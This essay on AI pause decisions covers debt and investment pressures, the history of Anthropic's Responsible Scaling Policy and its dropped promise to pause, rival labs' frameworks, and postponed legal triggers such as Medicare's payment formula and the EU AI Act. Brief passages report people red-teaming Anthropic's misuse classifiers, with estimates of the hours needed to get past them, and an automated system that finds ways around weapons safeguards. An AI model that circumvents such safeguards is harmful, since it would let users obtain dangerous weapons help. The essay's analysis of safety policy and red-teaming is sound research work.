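A is the company's value without debt, S is the value of its shares, and Y is the value of its debt. T is the time until default, r is the discount rate, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The cost φ is the most that new owners would have to pay after a default to make whichever change is harder to reverse. If φ is 10, the discount rate is 5 percent and default is certain in five years, debt reduces the company's value by at most 7.8.

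If new owners could make either change for free, debt would destroy no value. Debt also doesn't affect when the company patches, as long as the company stays far from default and new owners could patch for free.

Buhai's model is about when to release products, not when to pause. But a halt that a company can lift within a few weeks resembles a patch, while one that causes its research staff to disperse is more like a pivot. By this reasoning, debt should do little to discourage a short pause and more to discourage a long one. The limit also covers only the combined losses of shareholders and lenders, so a distortion that is small for them could be very large for the public.

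Debt is most dangerous when stopping would bankrupt the company, because the shareholders would then get nothing. Even after an alarm from the better test, the project has a one-in-three chance of being safe, so continuing is the better gamble for them, however much it might harm others.

### Investment and dependence in late 2026

Investment in AI is very large and growing quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This was 84 percent more than a year earlier and not far below the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, compared with at least $640 billion in their January forecasts.

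They have promised much more. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the future commitments of these four companies and Oracle at over $3 trillion, including leases, construction, energy and equipment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, almost eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

If a company must make a payment whether or not it pauses, that payment is as irrelevant to the decision as money already spent. But it becomes an obstacle to pausing if the company needs revenue from new models to cover it. A cloud company with large profits from other products could keep paying through a long pause, but a lab that relies on investors might not be able to. A lab about to sell shares to the public would have another reason to play down an alarm.

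Governments would also find a pause costly. The four companies' 2026 spending equals more than 2 percent of US economic output, although part of it goes abroad. Axios reported in November that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, an estimate the government had revised upward partly because of AI-driven business investment. A president who ordered a long pause would have to expect slower growth, at least for a while.

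Businesses and armed forces already rely on AI, though unevenly. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, 16 percent of US employees said they used it at work every day. Military use is harder to measure, but Newsweek reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran.

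A pause on new training would not interrupt any of this use, but it would strand unfinished training runs and data centers whose owners had counted on using them to train future models. Companies would keep earning money from the chips that serve existing models, and could move many of their training chips to the same work.

How much a company would lose in a pause depends on which activities the pause covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses a third of its chips for training and can find customers for half of those during a pause in training, leaving a sixth of all its chips idle. If chips last five years, a year-long pause would waste a fifth of the idle chips' value, or about 3 percent of what the company paid for all its chips. If the company also had to switch off its existing models, all its chips would be idle and the loss would be 20 percent.

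The larger loss would be the growth that investors expect from future models. A pause would especially hurt chipmakers and builders, because their income depends on new orders. They might therefore resist one more strongly than a lab that already has a profitable model.

### What makes stopping easier

Growth can also make a pause easier to afford. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as hot in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that earns enough from its existing models can pay its staff and bills while it stops training new ones. If its rivals stop too, those models will stay competitive for longer. But this works only while the company's income exceeds its fixed payments, and the commitments it signs for the next data centers raise those payments.

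Even very large sunk costs don't guarantee that a project will continue. The nuclear executive had said that nobody with any sense would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project, but in January 1982 a group of public utilities in Washington State abandoned two partly built reactors. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to pay for them. The utilities stopped because costs had soared and demand for electricity looked weaker than expected, so the case is little evidence of whether danger alone would have stopped them.

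The Shoreham reactor on Long Island is a closer parallel. The finished plant cost about $6 billion but never sold power commercially. Local opposition had grown after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and officials refused to approve an evacuation plan for the area. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant. It took visible harm from two accidents elsewhere, and years of conflict, to make people willing to write off a finished project.

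Voters sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure on AI data centers on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Opponents mainly worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence that people would support a pause because of catastrophic risk. The measures also restrict construction, not training, and companies can build elsewhere. But if a measure prevents a data center from being built at all, a later pause would strand less investment.

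## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can measure p, the chance that a developer acts on an alarm, before an alarm comes. But AI companies have shown how they treat promises to stop, and Anthropic has the longest record. In September 2023 it promised to pause, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise, having never paused under it.

### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first set of if-then commitments published by an AI company. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which resemble the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It promised to pause training or delay release if it became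 able to train stronger models before it could put the next level's safeguards in place.

Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the policy had an exception from the start. Under a footnote in the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

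Anthropic widened this escape clause in version 2, from October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate. An extreme emergency would be rare, but Anthropic could expect to face a less careful competitor, so the promise now depended heavily on what rivals did.

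People disagreed early on about whether such policies were pauses. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called them "pauses done right" because they specified in advance what would stop development and what would let it resume. Others objected that a company could comply without ever stopping, as long as its safeguards were ready in time or its tests never placed a model above the threshold.

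Both descriptions fit the text. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the goals were to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

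Some of Anthropic's staff gave outsiders a different impression. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first had to move up a level in May 2025, when it switched on ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of the model helping a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do this.

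As part of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. To prevent theft, Anthropic took several measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which slows the copying of a file as large as a model's weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in a changelog that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards rather than from a few employees stealing the model.

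Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. It is less certain how hard the models are to misuse. The same commenter estimated that about ten hours' work would get around any model's safeguards. A researcher who had tested Anthropic's safeguards replied that getting past the biology filters had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the flaw.

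The episode supports both sides of the 2023 dispute. The trigger worked as Hubinger had described, and Anthropic met its conditions without stopping.

### Version 3.0

Within a year, Anthropic was approaching the next thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version had a single, higher threshold for AI research, which would be reached when AI compressed two years of progress into one.

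Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, but stronger ones, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now only recommendations. The policy replaces the promise to pause with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. It justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

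In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite, one of which was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

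The second reason was that governments had done little. The third was that later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had described a level of security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and had concluded that it was "currently not possible".

The second reason has weakened most since February, because by December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. But Congress had passed none of them, and Karnofsky writes that slow regulation did not prompt the change.

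### Karnofsky's case against binding promises

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025 and led the work on it. In 2023 he had imagined a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to stop in time, but late enough for governments to take the danger seriously. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He argues that a company that paused alone in this zone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

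The invented project has such a zone. The developer should stop once the chance of danger exceeds 30 percent, and one alarm from the better test raises it to 67 percent. The developer would then have to stop alone, because a government that wanted 90 percent certainty before acting would need a second, independent alarm, which would raise the chance to 94 percent.

Karnofsky also describes how the promise affected the people judging the risk. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company's judgments were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

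This is a serious problem for any binding trigger. A developer that explains away half its alarms does no better than one that admits them all and ignores half. In the example, with the better test, both plans are worth 37.6, compared with 55.2 for a developer that does neither. If a binding promise leads a developer to explain away half its alarms, it is therefore better than an option whose holder admits every alarm only if that holder would act on fewer than half of them.

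The third part of the case is that a promise about an unknown future may require the wrong thing. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's focus on the theft of weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. The requirements for the next levels also seemed out of reach, so staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or hope the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner runs faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

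Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could someday be right, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would justify it. But those circumstances depend on politics and on what evidence would persuade people, and he has little confidence that anyone can write them down reliably in advance.

That is a good reason to revise unrealistic targets, but a weaker reason to drop every promise to stop. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise covering dangers it can define well. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments it could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

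Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic did not wait until the last possible moment to drop the promise, in case the safeguards worked out. He saw the policy distorting decisions every day, and thought the last moment might come soon. If Anthropic had also abandoned the promise just as it began to bind, other companies would have concluded that they could drop such commitments whenever they became inconvenient. Anthropic could have kept the old text and invoked the escape clause when necessary, but Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have reacted, and thinks two incompatible plans would have confused staff.

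Anthropic made the change before it had found that any model crossed the next threshold, which counts in its favor. But the change loosened its rule on stopping, and it came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model after publishing a report that admits high risk will not draw the same scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, as breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

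They became more positive on closer study. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to understate the risk it was adding. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their remaining concern is that the company still largely assesses its own work.

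The commenter who had heard about the mast argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He had told Anthropic staff for years that they would never be secure against states, and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it. He writes that they dismissed this. Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of effort, so Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked.

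Much of the AI safety field spent the years after 2023 on tests for the "if" and policies for the "then", and the same commenter thinks this was a huge waste because no country adopted if-then rules. Karnofsky's account partly supports him. Several laws now require companies to publish a policy like Anthropic's, but Karnofsky writes that none has come close to requiring a pause under particular circumstances. Hubinger says he always expected these policies to work by becoming regulation, which he came to think was extremely unlikely.

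Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, questions how far anyone should trust the company's judgment instead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects to its strategy of leading the industry in order to raise standards. In his view, this draws rivals into a faster race, and the standards it works toward are still woefully inadequate.

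### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains two conditional promises to delay development or release, both limited to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the overall rate of AI progress.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the gap between American labs is usually no more than a few months, so this pause would probably be short. The second promise applies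 if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about rivals. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is looser. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

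The two clauses differ most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can show that a rival has acted recklessly. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it expects to lack often. The clauses could lead to the same result when companies can see what their rivals are doing, but when they can't, OpenAI's favors caution and Anthropic's favors continuing development.

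The September calls for a slower pace came two months after version 3.4. They changed Anthropic's plans and actions, but the company did not restore its old promise to pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the speed of research. In his November essay, Amodei describes the company's latest steps as voluntary and says it hopes to formalize them over time.

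Amodei also wants a law that is close to the 2023 promise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which would remove much of the company's reason for abandoning the promise.

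### Why a sensible promise may not last

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build flood defenses there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build. The government doesn't need to be weak-willed for this to happen, because refusing protection is its best plan only until people build.

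A promise to pause can fail in the same way. If the company in the invented project would bear only 60 of the loss of 300, going ahead and ignoring all alarms is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68 to the company. Stopping at every alarm from the better test is worth 64.8, so the company would not stop out of self-interest.

Now suppose that a credible promise to stop is worth 10 to the company, because it attracts careful staff and reassures regulators. Making the promise and keeping it is worth 74.8, which makes it the best plan at the start. But by the time an alarm comes, the company has already received the 10. It would lose 20 by stopping and an average of 6.7 by continuing, so it continues. If staff and regulators foresee this, the promise earns the company nothing, and it ends up with 68.

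The company would keep the promise if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 13.3, the difference between the two losses. For a voluntary policy, most of that penalty is embarrassment, which a company can reduce by announcing a principled revision before the alarm. An outside regulator could impose a larger penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids the problem because the regulator in their model never has a reason to abandon it.

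Karnofsky's account is mostly about learning that a plan was bad. This differs from time inconsistency, where people could have predicted the change. The grey zone seems to have surprised Karnofsky. The pressure from rivals was not a surprise, since Anthropic had an escape clause for it from 2024, and at least one critic had predicted that Anthropic would drop the security requirement.

### An option, a commitment or neither

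Anthropic's decision has three possible interpretations. The company may have kept a useful option to pause while dropping a badly designed duty to do so. It may have given up a commitment that was influencing others. Or it may never have been likely to pause for long, and only admitted this. In the example, if p was only 10 percent even with the promise, the plan was worth 23.5, and dropping the promise could reduce that value by at most 3.5.

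If the first interpretation is right, Anthropic will sometimes stop without having to, and there is some evidence that it does. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. The company also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring. No incident prompted the six-week training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

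These steps show that the company can pause briefly, but they were not very costly tests of its resolve. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after it announced the training delay. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company had said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Anthropic was asking for a shared option to pause, which is little evidence of whether it would pause alone.

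If the promise was a valuable commitment, other people's behavior should have become worse after it ended. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's in 2023, so the policy had influence, though the promise to pause may not have been the part that influenced them. Evidence that ending the promise did harm would include rivals citing version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy when they weaken their own rules, or Anthropic missing safety goals that the threat of a pause would once have made urgent.

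Anthropic did, however, meet one early goal ahead of schedule. It had given itself until 1 January 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. But it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, so this is weak evidence that it will reach harder ones.

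For long pauses, the third interpretation has the best support. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Records from before February 2026 could settle the matter. If Anthropic's leaders had set aside money for a long halt and planned what to do about staff and customers, they took the promise seriously. If they had only discussed how to revise it, p was probably close to zero.

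An empty promise can do harm if people rely on it. Someone who accepted continued development in 2023 because they expected Anthropic to stop at the next threshold valued the plan at 55.2 when it was worth little more than 20.

The training delay may soon provide better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. An extension that let a rival overtake Anthropic would show that the company can act on its own judgment to its own disadvantage, even without a promise.

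## Legal triggers that were postponed or repealed

A law of the kind Amodei wants could impose penalties that a company cannot remove. Legislatures can still amend their own laws, though, and they often schedule enforcement of a duty to begin years after enacting it, which gives them time to change it.

A deferred trigger is a legal duty enacted now that takes effect only at a later date or when a stated condition is met. A trigger set by date occurs once and needs no measurement. If the trigger is instead a measured condition, such as a budget deficit above a fixed limit, it can recur every year, and someone has to calculate whether the condition is met. Lawmakers or regulators postponed, weakened or repealed all six triggers in the table.

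| Law | What was to set it off | Changes before or instead of full effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare payment formula (1997) | Spending on doctors above a target | 17 overrides | Repealed in 2015 |
| US deficit targets (1985) | Forecast deficit above a yearly limit | Targets raised in 1987 | Replaced in 1990 |
| US tax on costly health plans (2010) | The year 2018 | Two postponements | Repealed in 2019 |
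| California zero-emission mandate (1990) | Model year 1998 | Relaxed in 1996, 1998, 2001, 2003 and 2008 | Tightened in 2012 and 2022, federal permission revoked in 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI (2024) | 2 August 2026 | One postponement | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | 1 February 2026 | One postponement | Replaced, with the new law due on 1 January 2027 |

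Postponement can be sensible, because a legislature that discovers a technology is not ready should use what it has learned. To distinguish this from a failure to act, it helps to ask what lawmakers had learned since enacting the duty, and what was going to happen in the extra time that could make the duty work better or show that it was a mistake. If the objections are old and nobody has any work to do before the new date, the delay produces no new information and only allows more time for harm.

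### Medicare's payment formula

Medicare, the US health program for older people, pays doctors a set fee for each service. *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012) explains that Congress worried controlling fees would not control total spending. In 1997 Congress therefore added the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that set a spending target that rose with the economy, prices and the number of patients. If doctors' total billing exceeded the target, Medicare had to cut every doctor's fees.

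Fees fell by about 5 percent in 2002. Congress overrode every later cut with temporary "patches". The American College of Cardiology's *SGR is History, Now What?* (2015) counts 17 of them. The patches generally left the spending target unchanged, so the excess carried over and made the next cut larger. The scheduled cut was 4.4 percent for 2003 and 27.4 percent for 2012.

Congress passed five patches in 2010 alone. The last two patches before repeal raised fees by 0.5 percent for three months and then froze them for a year (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, 2014). When the freeze ran out in March 2015, a 21 percent cut was due and the Senate had left for recess. According to the American Thoracic Society's *House Passes SGR bill, Senate Delays Vote* (2015), Congress was counting on the Medicare agency to hold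 doctors' claims until a fix passed. President Obama signed the repeal on 16 April (Hahn and Blom, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*, 2015).

Congress had a good reason to drop the formula. A doctor who ordered fewer tests saved Medicare money but took the same cut as everyone else, so the formula gave individual doctors no reason to economize. But the commission that advises Congress on Medicare had recommended repeal in 2001, before the first override, and the patches that followed used no new information.

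Budget accounting explains much of the delay. Official forecasts assumed that the cuts would happen, so repeal counted as new spending. The 2015 act was expected to add about $140 billion to deficits over a decade, while a patch for a few months looked cheap. Relias Media's *Congress Repeals Sustainable Growth Rate* puts the total cost of the patches at $150 billion, about as much as the act was expected to add to deficits.

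The threatened cuts were still of some use, because Congress paid for most of the patches by trimming other spending, mainly on health care, which it might not have done without the threat.

### The deficit targets of 1985

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act was meant to eliminate the federal deficit in six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains that the act set a deficit limit for each year, falling from $172 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the limit, the president had to order a sequester, a set of automatic cuts across many programs. The sponsors hoped Congress would agree on better cuts to avoid these blunt ones.

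In its first year, the trigger automatically cut $11.7 billion from the budget. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* describes this as the only significant sequester until 2013. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the official who decided on the cuts could not have that role because Congress could remove him. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office. The same act raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

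By the autumn of 1990, a weakening economy and the rescue of failed savings banks had raised deficit forecasts, and the trigger required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on the spending it approved each year and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits be offset by tax increases or spending cuts elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sequestration Process and Across-the-Board Spending Cuts for FY2000* describes the new system.

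Because a deficit depends on the economy as well as on what Congress votes for, the old targets demanded the deepest cuts in a recession, when they would do the most damage. Congress had learned this by then, and the new rules covered only what it controlled. The old trigger had also proved easy to game. Because it used forecasts, an optimistic one could avoid a sequester. Moving a military payday into another fiscal year could also avoid one.

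Economists already knew in 1985, when Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, that recessions increase deficits, and Congress changed the law each time its deficit limits became painful. The original act limited the 1990 deficit to $36 billion, but the actual deficit was $221 billion.

Even so, the act may have restrained spending. Mitchell (1990) calculated in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* that federal spending had grown by 1.4 percent a year after inflation since the act, compared with 4 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. Mitchell was defending the law for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the comparison gives it credit for the end of Ronald Reagan's military buildup. Still, a legal trigger can influence decisions in the years before legislators postpone or repeal it.

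### The tax on costly health plans

To help pay for extending health insurance to millions of people, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a 40 percent tax on expensive employer health plans. The tax would apply to the part of a plan's cost above $10,200 a year for one person or $27,500 for a family. Most economists liked it because employer health insurance is otherwise untaxed, which encourages companies to offer costlier plans instead of higher wages.

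An early version of the bill would have started the tax in 2013. After unions objected, Congress moved the date to 2018, when Obama would be out of office even if he won a second term. The law's main insurance subsidies began in 2014, four years before the tax was due.

In December 2015 Congress postponed the tax until 2020. In January 2018 it postponed the tax again, until 2022, and then repealed it in December 2019. The House had already voted 419 to 6 for repeal, even though the tax was expected to raise nearly $200 billion over ten years. All three changes were part of larger bills to fund the government, so a member who wanted to vote against a change had to vote against the whole bill.

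Opponents argued that the tax would hit workers whose plans were expensive because the workers were older or lived where care cost more, not because the plans were generous. They also pointed out that employers had begun to raise deductibles to keep their plans under the threshold. Both criticisms were fair, but Congress had heard the first in 2009 and had partly addressed it by setting higher thresholds for some groups. Neither postponement came with a study, a trial or a revised design.

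Premiums did rise more slowly than forecasters had expected, so the tax would have affected fewer plans at first. This new information was a poor reason for delay because it meant the tax would be easier to bear. This case is the clearest failure to act of the six.

A later Congress is entitled to disagree with an earlier one, but the Congress of 2010 had used the expected revenue to justify spending that later Congresses kept. Under a plan to expand AI now and add safety measures later, later lawmakers could likewise keep the expansion and drop the safety measures.

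### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars had to make up 2 percent of sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, which nobody was mass-producing. General Motors had shown a promising electric prototype that January.

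The board reviewed progress every two years. In 1995 a panel of battery experts it had appointed concluded that advanced batteries would not be in commercial production by 1998. In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return the carmakers agreed to continue their battery research and put up to 3,750 electric cars on the road.

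The board made further concessions in 1998, when it let carmakers meet more than half of the 2003 requirement with very clean gasoline cars, and in 2001, when it gave more credit to hybrids. Carmakers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule. The board's 2003 version took effect in 2005 and let carmakers comply by building a small number of fuel-cell cars instead of battery cars. General Motors, which said it had spent about $1 billion on its electric car, the EV1, took back the roughly 1,100 it had built and destroyed most of them.

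The 1996 decision does well on both questions. The panel's finding was new and concerned whether the cars could be built, and the board secured research and road trials for the extra years. The panel also seems to have been right, since even the later EV1s could go only a little over 100 miles on a charge. If carmakers had been required to make one car in ten electric in 2003, they would probably have sold those cars at a heavy loss.

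The rule was supposed to make carmakers develop better batteries, but those that expected the board to review their progress and relax the deadline had less reason to do so. The economist Dennis Yao had modeled this problem in 1988, using car emission standards as the example. When a regulator cannot tell whether an industry is unable or unwilling to meet a standard, the industry has a reason to hold back on research. If the regulator then postpones the standard because the industry is not ready, the industry may be unready because it expected the postponement.

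Yet the mandate probably sped up progress. Carmakers and the federal government set up a joint battery research program in 1991, and patents on electric vehicles rose over the following decade. The weakened rule also let carmakers that sold too few clean cars buy credits from those that sold more. Tesla's first quarterly profit, $11 million in early 2013, depended on $68 million from selling these credits. But the lithium-ion batteries that finally made electric cars practical had improved largely because of demand for laptops and phones, which had nothing to do with California's mandate.

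The board also tightened the rule once batteries were better, in 2012 and again in 2022, when it required all new cars sold from 2035 to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids. No legislature in the other three older cases tightened its rule. As with a company's thresholds, changes in both directions are a sign of learning. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter of the state's new car sales in 2024.

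The board, made up of appointed officials with engineers on staff, changed the dates but kept the goal. But California needs federal permission for the 2022 version, and in June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking that permission. California sued.

### Europe's duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses, and a year later for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. Companies would normally show that they complied by following technical standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August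 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the date with a condition. The duties would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Even without that confirmation, they would start by 2 December 2027 for most uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) confirms that these replaced the readiness condition in the final text. Lawmakers chose the two backstop dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

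The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. Standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Niestadt notes that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical.

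The delay does fairly well on the first question, because when the act became law, the Commission still expected the standards in 2025. It also does well on the second, because one of the missing standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and the others are still in development. But a company can comply without the standards. Following them gives it a legal presumption of compliance, so their absence only made compliance more expensive and less certain.

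Governments also caused some of the unreadiness themselves. Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the member states' delays mattered even more than the missing standards. When a government postpones its own deadline because it failed to prepare, the decision reflects very little learning about AI.

Caroli also criticizes the Commission for putting the postponement into a larger package instead of a quick separate bill. If lawmakers had not agreed on the whole package by 2 August, the old duties would have applied for a few months and then stopped, which put them under pressure to accept it. From the other side of the debate, Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of companies, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and left the duties almost unchanged.

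The sixteen-month delay increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply with the duties. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the duties start, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the same regulation banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, and that the ban took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026.

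### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act included a delay from the beginning. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and urged the industry to use the time before the law applied to "fine tune the provisions". The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he told reporters a 2026 start would leave "ample time for any improvements".

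The act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and insurance. According to News From The States, it would have required companies to assess the risks, take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination and publish details of how they used AI. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

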